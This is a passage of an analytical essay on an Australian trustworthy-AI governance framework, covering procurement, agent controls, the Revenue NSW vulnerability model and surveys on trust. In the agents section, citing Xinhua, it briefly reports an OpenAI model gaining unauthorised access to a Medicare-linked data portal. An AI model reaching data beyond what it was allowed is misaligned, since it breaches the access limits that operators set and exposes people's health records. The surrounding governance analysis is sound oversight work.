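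Gillespie and colleagues noted that buying AI responsibly differs "markedly" from buying ordinary IT, yet none of their key considerations lists what to ask a supplier. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre is more specific. It advises buyers to request technical details and test results, compare the results with their own criteria, and include duties to provide information in contracts. It also asks developers of general-purpose AI to disclose their sources of training data, but only as far as possible while protecting commercially sensitive information. A small company has little power to insist, so if a vendor refuses, the company has to accept the missing information or find a more open product.

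AI agents create a different problem, because they take actions to reach a goal. A hiring agent might read the applications, look people up online and send the rejections. Some of the framework's advice applies well to agents, including staged release, backup processes and human control. But its security chapter covers protecting AI systems and data from people, and has no step for limiting what an AI system itself may open, change or send. According to Xinhua, an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access in June 2026 to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

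Newer guidance addresses this. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its international partners warned in May that agents bring security, governance and accountability risks that differ from those of traditional software or generative AI. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the agencies advised organisations to use agents mainly for low-risk tasks, deny them unrestricted access to sensitive data, and introduce them gradually. In June the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) added a section on agents to its technical standard for Australian government bodies. Under the standard, authorised staff should be able to watch an agent in real time, intervene, and pause or stop it. The standard also includes points at which an agent must wait for human approval. For the hiring agent, the obvious point is just before the rejections go out.

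Responsibility is harder to assign when agents from different organisations deal with each other, for example when an applicant's agent negotiates an interview with the company's agent. The framework's record of who makes key decisions covers only one side of that exchange. The Gradient Institute has studied such interactions, and the Australian AI Safety Institute chose the study as its first publication, according to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026).

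### Comparison with current standards

The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's guidance is the closest current Australian equivalent to the framework. It covers similar topics in six practices and is also voluntary.

| Issue | Framework (2020) | National Artificial Intelligence Centre (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | Fair human review as a goal, with no procedure | A documented process for complaints and replies; staff who can start redress; checks for patterns across complaints |
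| Fairness | Tests for "unfair bias", without naming one | Acceptance criteria set before testing, but no named fairness test |
| Approval | A record of who makes key decisions | Written approval, with reasons, from the person accountable for the system |
| Incidents | A channel for reporting risks | Reports of serious incidents to regulators or the public, and exchange of information with developers |
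| Ending use | A backup if an automated process fails | Criteria for shutting a system down, a person in charge, and alternatives for critical functions |

The newer guidance is generally easier to act on, especially on contestability. But it sets no deadline for answering an appeal, and it defines unfairness as "unjustified" differential treatment, which leaves the organisation to decide what is justified. The framework makes some recommendations that the centre's six practices do not, such as linking pay to good conduct and including affected communities in the body that reviews an organisation's AI.

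The centre aligned its guidance with ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles, plans and processes through which an organisation governs its AI. In 2020 Gillespie and colleagues could only report that international bodies were working on AI standards. An organisation following the framework's advice on certification can now ask outside auditors to certify it against this specific standard. But the certificate covers the management system and does not show that a particular AI system is fair. The company in the hiring example could earn one by setting targets, keeping records and reviewing its results, and would still have to decide whether a selection ratio of 0.6 was acceptable.

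## Who has used it, and do practices like these earn trust?

Nearly all the documented use of the framework comes from the two institutions that published it. KPMG's most extensive use came in March 2023, when it worked with the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), an industry body for technology companies, on a guide to adopting AI and a separate "Checklist for Trustworthy AI". The checklist applies the framework, according to iTnews' *How governments and businesses can build trust in and realise the potential*, which draws on an interview with two KPMG partners. KPMG's *Navigating AI* (2023) lists six headings for the checklist, which are the framework's six dimensions in a different order.

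This is the closest the framework has come to adoption by an outside body. Bushell-Embling (2023), in *AIIA publishes navigating AI report*, names the association as the publisher of both papers. Ed Husic, then Australia's science minister, launched them, according to Australian Associated Press' *Guardrails and guidelines as AI embeds itself deeper*. KPMG and the association then held promotional events in seven cities, with Gillespie on the Brisbane panel. But the association was advising other organisations, and KPMG had helped write the advice. No outside organisation is known to have run its own AI systems under the framework, although a company could do so without telling anyone.

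The University of Queensland has mostly recommended the framework. In its guide to building trust in AI at work, *Trust in the Machine* (2023), Gillespie refers organisations to the framework for practical help.

A University of Queensland team including Gillespie and Curtis also set out to build a questionnaire that public agencies could use to assess how well their practices matched the principles of trustworthy AI. The university says the questionnaire would draw on the reports written with KPMG and on field research on AI in public services. The team planned to pilot it and then check whether an agency's answers predicted people's trust in its AI systems and their willingness to use them. That would have supplied some of the evidence of effectiveness missing from the 2020 report. The university's list of Curtis's publications runs to 2026 and includes no such tool. The team may not have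 finished it, or her colleagues may have released it without her.

### KPMG's later approach

By December 2023 KPMG's international network had its own framework, Trusted AI. KPMG (2023) describes it as an approach to designing, building, deploying and using AI responsibly, with a set of "ethical pillars" and the general principles that AI should be values-driven, human-centric and trustworthy. The latest version keeps these principles (KPMG, 2026).

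The ten pillars of KPMG's Trusted AI include fairness, explainability, security, privacy and accountability, which are also in the 2020 framework. This overlap doesn't show that one came from the other, because most AI guidelines cover the same topics. Contestability and shared benefits are elements of the 2020 framework but not pillars of Trusted AI. KPMG's *Trusted AI Framework* also calls for AI systems that save energy and limit carbon emissions, whereas the 2020 framework covers the environment only briefly, as one kind of harm to assess.

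KPMG Australia uses Trusted AI to govern its own systems. Kath McNiff, a KPMG employee writing for the think tank CEDA, says that the firm reviews every generative AI system against it. A council of senior staff, with one independent member from outside the firm, leads this work. McNiff's main example is KymChat, an internal chatbot that lets staff use ChatGPT in a protected environment. During testing, KPMG labelled it as a trial version and tracked every request. McNiff says its accuracy rose from 60 to 94 per cent after the team gave it curated sets of documents. *Navigating AI* (2023), KPMG's booklet about the events with the AIIA, instead reports a rise from 40–50 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. The two accounts may cover different periods, and neither explains how KPMG measured accuracy.

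The firm's newer "system cards" are more informative, because they score a system on each pillar and give reasons. In one card (KPMG, 2026), the system gets very high marks for security, privacy and fairness, among others. It loses marks for occasional hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and for lacking an automatic fail-safe. It has no score for data integrity, because KPMG couldn't get access to the data behind another company's model. Buyers of general-purpose AI face this traceability problem, and KPMG could not solve it despite its size and its own governance council.

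### Revenue NSW

None of this shows whether the recommended practices work. The most detailed field evidence comes from a study Curtis co-wrote (Smith, Gillespie and colleagues, 2026). *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services* examines Revenue NSW, which collects taxes and fines for the Australian state of New South Wales.

Revenue NSW can take an unpaid fine directly from a debtor's bank account by sending the bank a "garnishee order". It usually sends the debtor at least three notices beforehand, but gives no warning when it issues the order. It issued 6,905 orders in 2010–11. Smith and colleagues put the number in 2018 at 1.6 million, while the NSW Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public agencies, reported 1,517,748 for 2017–18 in *Revenue NSW* (2024). From January 2016, software handled the whole process for the four major banks. It applied rules to a database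 of unpaid fines and sent the banks a list of debtors overnight, without anyone approving the orders. Some people discovered they had lost their entire balance when they couldn't pay for groceries.

In September 2018 the agency added a machine-learning model to take vulnerable people off the list. Developers trained it on the records of 60,000 people staff had already judged eligible for a refund. The model compares other debtors with them on more than 20 attributes, such as age, address, type of offence, amount owed and time in prison. If a debtor scores above 35 per cent, the software removes them from the list. A caseworker then reviews the case and may offer an alternative to payment, such as drug rehabilitation or an education programme.

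Smith and colleagues identified six approaches that they believe helped the agency to win trust.

| Approach | Example at Revenue NSW |
|---|---|
| Benevolent purpose | The model can stop a seizure but can't start one |
| "Radical honesty" | Managers met regularly with the Ombudsman, legal aid and union delegates, and asked what they had missed |
| Diverse expertise | Data scientists listened to calls from debtors and asked how caseworkers recognised hardship |
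| Rigorous testing | Staff compare the model in use with a newly trained version at least every three months |
| Human discretion | Caseworkers can overrule the model |
| Support from law and oversight | The agency asked for a change in the law to end its power to imprison people over unpaid fines |

Several of these resemble elements of the framework, including performance, human oversight and "do no harm". The developers also put explainability ahead of possible gains in accuracy. They chose decision trees over neural networks, which are harder to interpret, so that staff could trace how the model reached a score.

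A vulnerable person whom the model misses stays on the list and can still lose money she needs, although Smith and colleagues write that the design prevented the model's mistakes from disadvantaging anyone. Their claim is true of people the model wrongly flags as vulnerable, who avoid having money seized.

It is also unclear how often this happens. The agency reported that the model was 96 per cent accurate in a 2018 test on 250,000 customers, using its own staff's judgements as the correct answers. About 60,000 of the agency's four million customer records, or 1.5 per cent, were for vulnerable people. If the test group had a similar proportion and "accurate" meant the share of all customers classified correctly, a program that flagged nobody would have scored 98.5 per cent. Smith and colleagues add that the model had a high rate of false negatives, but they define these as people wrongly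 classified as vulnerable, who are usually called false positives.

### The contrast with robodebt

Smith and colleagues compare this case with robodebt, the federal welfare debt scheme, which was meant to raise revenue. The scheme relied on crude rules and inadequate data, and recipients had to prove they owed nothing. The agency failed to consult important outside bodies and told staff to accept the system's calculations and discourage challenges. It kept the scheme going for three years despite ample evidence of errors. KPMG points out that robodebt involved no AI, so it is a lesson about automation in general.

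The comparison is uneven because robodebt demanded money from people, whereas Revenue NSW's model protected them from losing it. People have less reason to distrust a program that protects them. The garnishee system that the agency added the model to is a closer match for robodebt. That system was fully automated at first, harmed vulnerable people, and was unlawful.

The Ombudsman found in 2024 that the agency's use of the garnishee system for fines had been "contrary to law" from January 2016 to March 2019. State law allows an order only if an authorised person is satisfied that the conditions for it are met, but no person was making that judgement. The vulnerability model was in use for the last six months of this period.

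In March 2019 the agency began requiring an official's approval before the list went to the banks. The official received one summary covering all the selected debtors, typically thousands, with a green or red light for each rule. The software had already applied the same rules, so the lights were almost always green. The Ombudsman found that this arrangement was "wrong" until March 2022, because it didn't give officials a clear and complete basis for their decisions or record those decisions properly. It is a good example of formal human oversight that leaves the human little to decide.

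Smith and colleagues treat the agency too generously here. They describe automation with this kind of oversight as legal but morally wrong. But in his report, the NSW Ombudsman used "wrong" as a legal category of maladministration and did not conclude that the orders were lawful. Smith and colleagues also write that the agency sought legal advice and kept its AI system in line with legislation. But when the Ombudsman inquired in November 2019, the agency replied that it had taken no legal advice on automating garnishee orders and didn't need any. It obtained written advice in early 2022. The state's Solicitor General advised in 2023 that the version in use since May 2022 was lawful. The NSW Government says the agency has committed to all of the Ombudsman's recommendations.

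The Ombudsman did not investigate the design of the vulnerability model. But the state government presented the model as an example of trustworthy AI in 2021, when the process around it was still defective.

### Why complaints fell

Smith and colleagues' main evidence of public trust is a fall in complaints about garnishee orders. The Ombudsman counted 214 "actionable" complaints in 2015–16 and 28 in 2019–20, a drop of 87 per cent. The model looks less important to this drop when the figures are viewed year by year.

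| Financial year | Actionable complaints | Changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 214 | Full automation (January 2016) |
| 2016–17 | 118 | Protected minimum balance (August 2016) |
| 2017–18 | 96 | Minimum balance becomes law (June 2018) |
| 2018–19 | 40 | Vulnerability model (September 2018); approval by an official (March 2019) |
| 2019–20 | 28 | System suspended (from 24 March 2020) |

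Complaints fell by 186, and 118 of that drop (63 per cent) came before the model existed. The protected balance is a likely cause, since it stopped the agency from emptying people's accounts. In the same period the agency also stopped charging debtors $65 for every order and began basing hardship refunds on individual circumstances. The model may well have contributed to the later fall from 96 to 40, but human approval began in the same year.

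Smith and colleagues write that the Ombudsman attributed the decline to the vulnerability model. But in the sentence they quote from, he credited the agency's changes in general, naming both the protected balance and the model.

Complaints are also an indirect measure of trust. A debtor may stop complaining because she still has money for food, even if she trusts the agency no more than before. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure public trust. For privacy reasons they couldn't identify the debtors, and their 14 interviewees were agency staff, regulators, other officials and a politician.

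They chose the case because people had already accepted the system and the government had praised it. The agency helped them find interviewees, checked the paper for accuracy and approved it for publication. A grant attached to Gillespie's KPMG-funded chair, by then at the University of Melbourne, supported the research. The team studied seven other public-sector cases and found that agencies with trusted AI systems had first spent several years improving their data and customer service. Those improvements alone might explain much of the trust.

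The case doesn't test the framework either. Revenue NSW introduced its model two years before the framework appeared, and Smith and colleagues don't cite the 2020 report. At most, the case shows that an agency under heavy criticism used similar practices while repairing a harmful system, and that complaints fell.

### What people say and how they respond

Surveys cover far more people, but respondents are judging imagined situations. Smith and colleagues cite two that Gillespie's team ran with KPMG. In the 2023 survey, 95 per cent of respondents across 17 countries rated the principles and practices of trustworthy AI as important for their trust. In the 2025 survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries, 83 per cent said they would be more willing to trust AI systems with safeguards such as accuracy monitoring, human intervention and laws on responsible use.

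These answers show that the practices are popular almost everywhere, but people don't always wait for the safeguards they say they want. Many Australians were using AI regularly before the government moved towards mandatory standards. Regular use doesn't prove trust, since people may use a system they distrust because it is convenient or their employer expects it.

*Necessary but not Sufficient* (Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments on whether ethics review and human oversight increase trust in AI that screens job applicants. Curtis was one of its ten authors. In an experiment with 267 people, those who learned that an ethics board had reviewed the system trusted and accepted it more than those who heard nothing about a review. A further experiment with 653 people broadly repeated this result. It also found that ethics review combined with human oversight of the system's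 output increased trust, but human oversight alone did not.

This result is surprising because participants also said in their own words that human oversight mattered to them. What people say would reassure them may not match what actually does. Average trust stayed low even with the safeguards, which is why the researchers called them "necessary but not sufficient". But the experiments don't show that the safeguards are necessary, since people might come to trust a system for other reasons, such as long experience of good results. The experiments also measured trust and acceptance, so they don't show whether anyone would withdraw a real job application.

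The findings favour the framework's advice to set up an ethics board. But the participants were only given information about a review and couldn't judge its quality, so a company whose board approves everything could gain as much trust as one whose board finds and fixes serious faults. A senior leader at Revenue NSW mocked this kind of assurance in an interview with Smith and colleagues: "My committee doesn't understand anything, but I have a committee."

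Good practice can also reduce trust for a time. The same leader said that the agency's openness about its problems initially set trust back "a little bit", but that people later trusted the agency more because it had been honest. This is one insider's recollection, but it suggests that judging organisations by short-term changes in trust may favour those that hide their faults over those that admit them.
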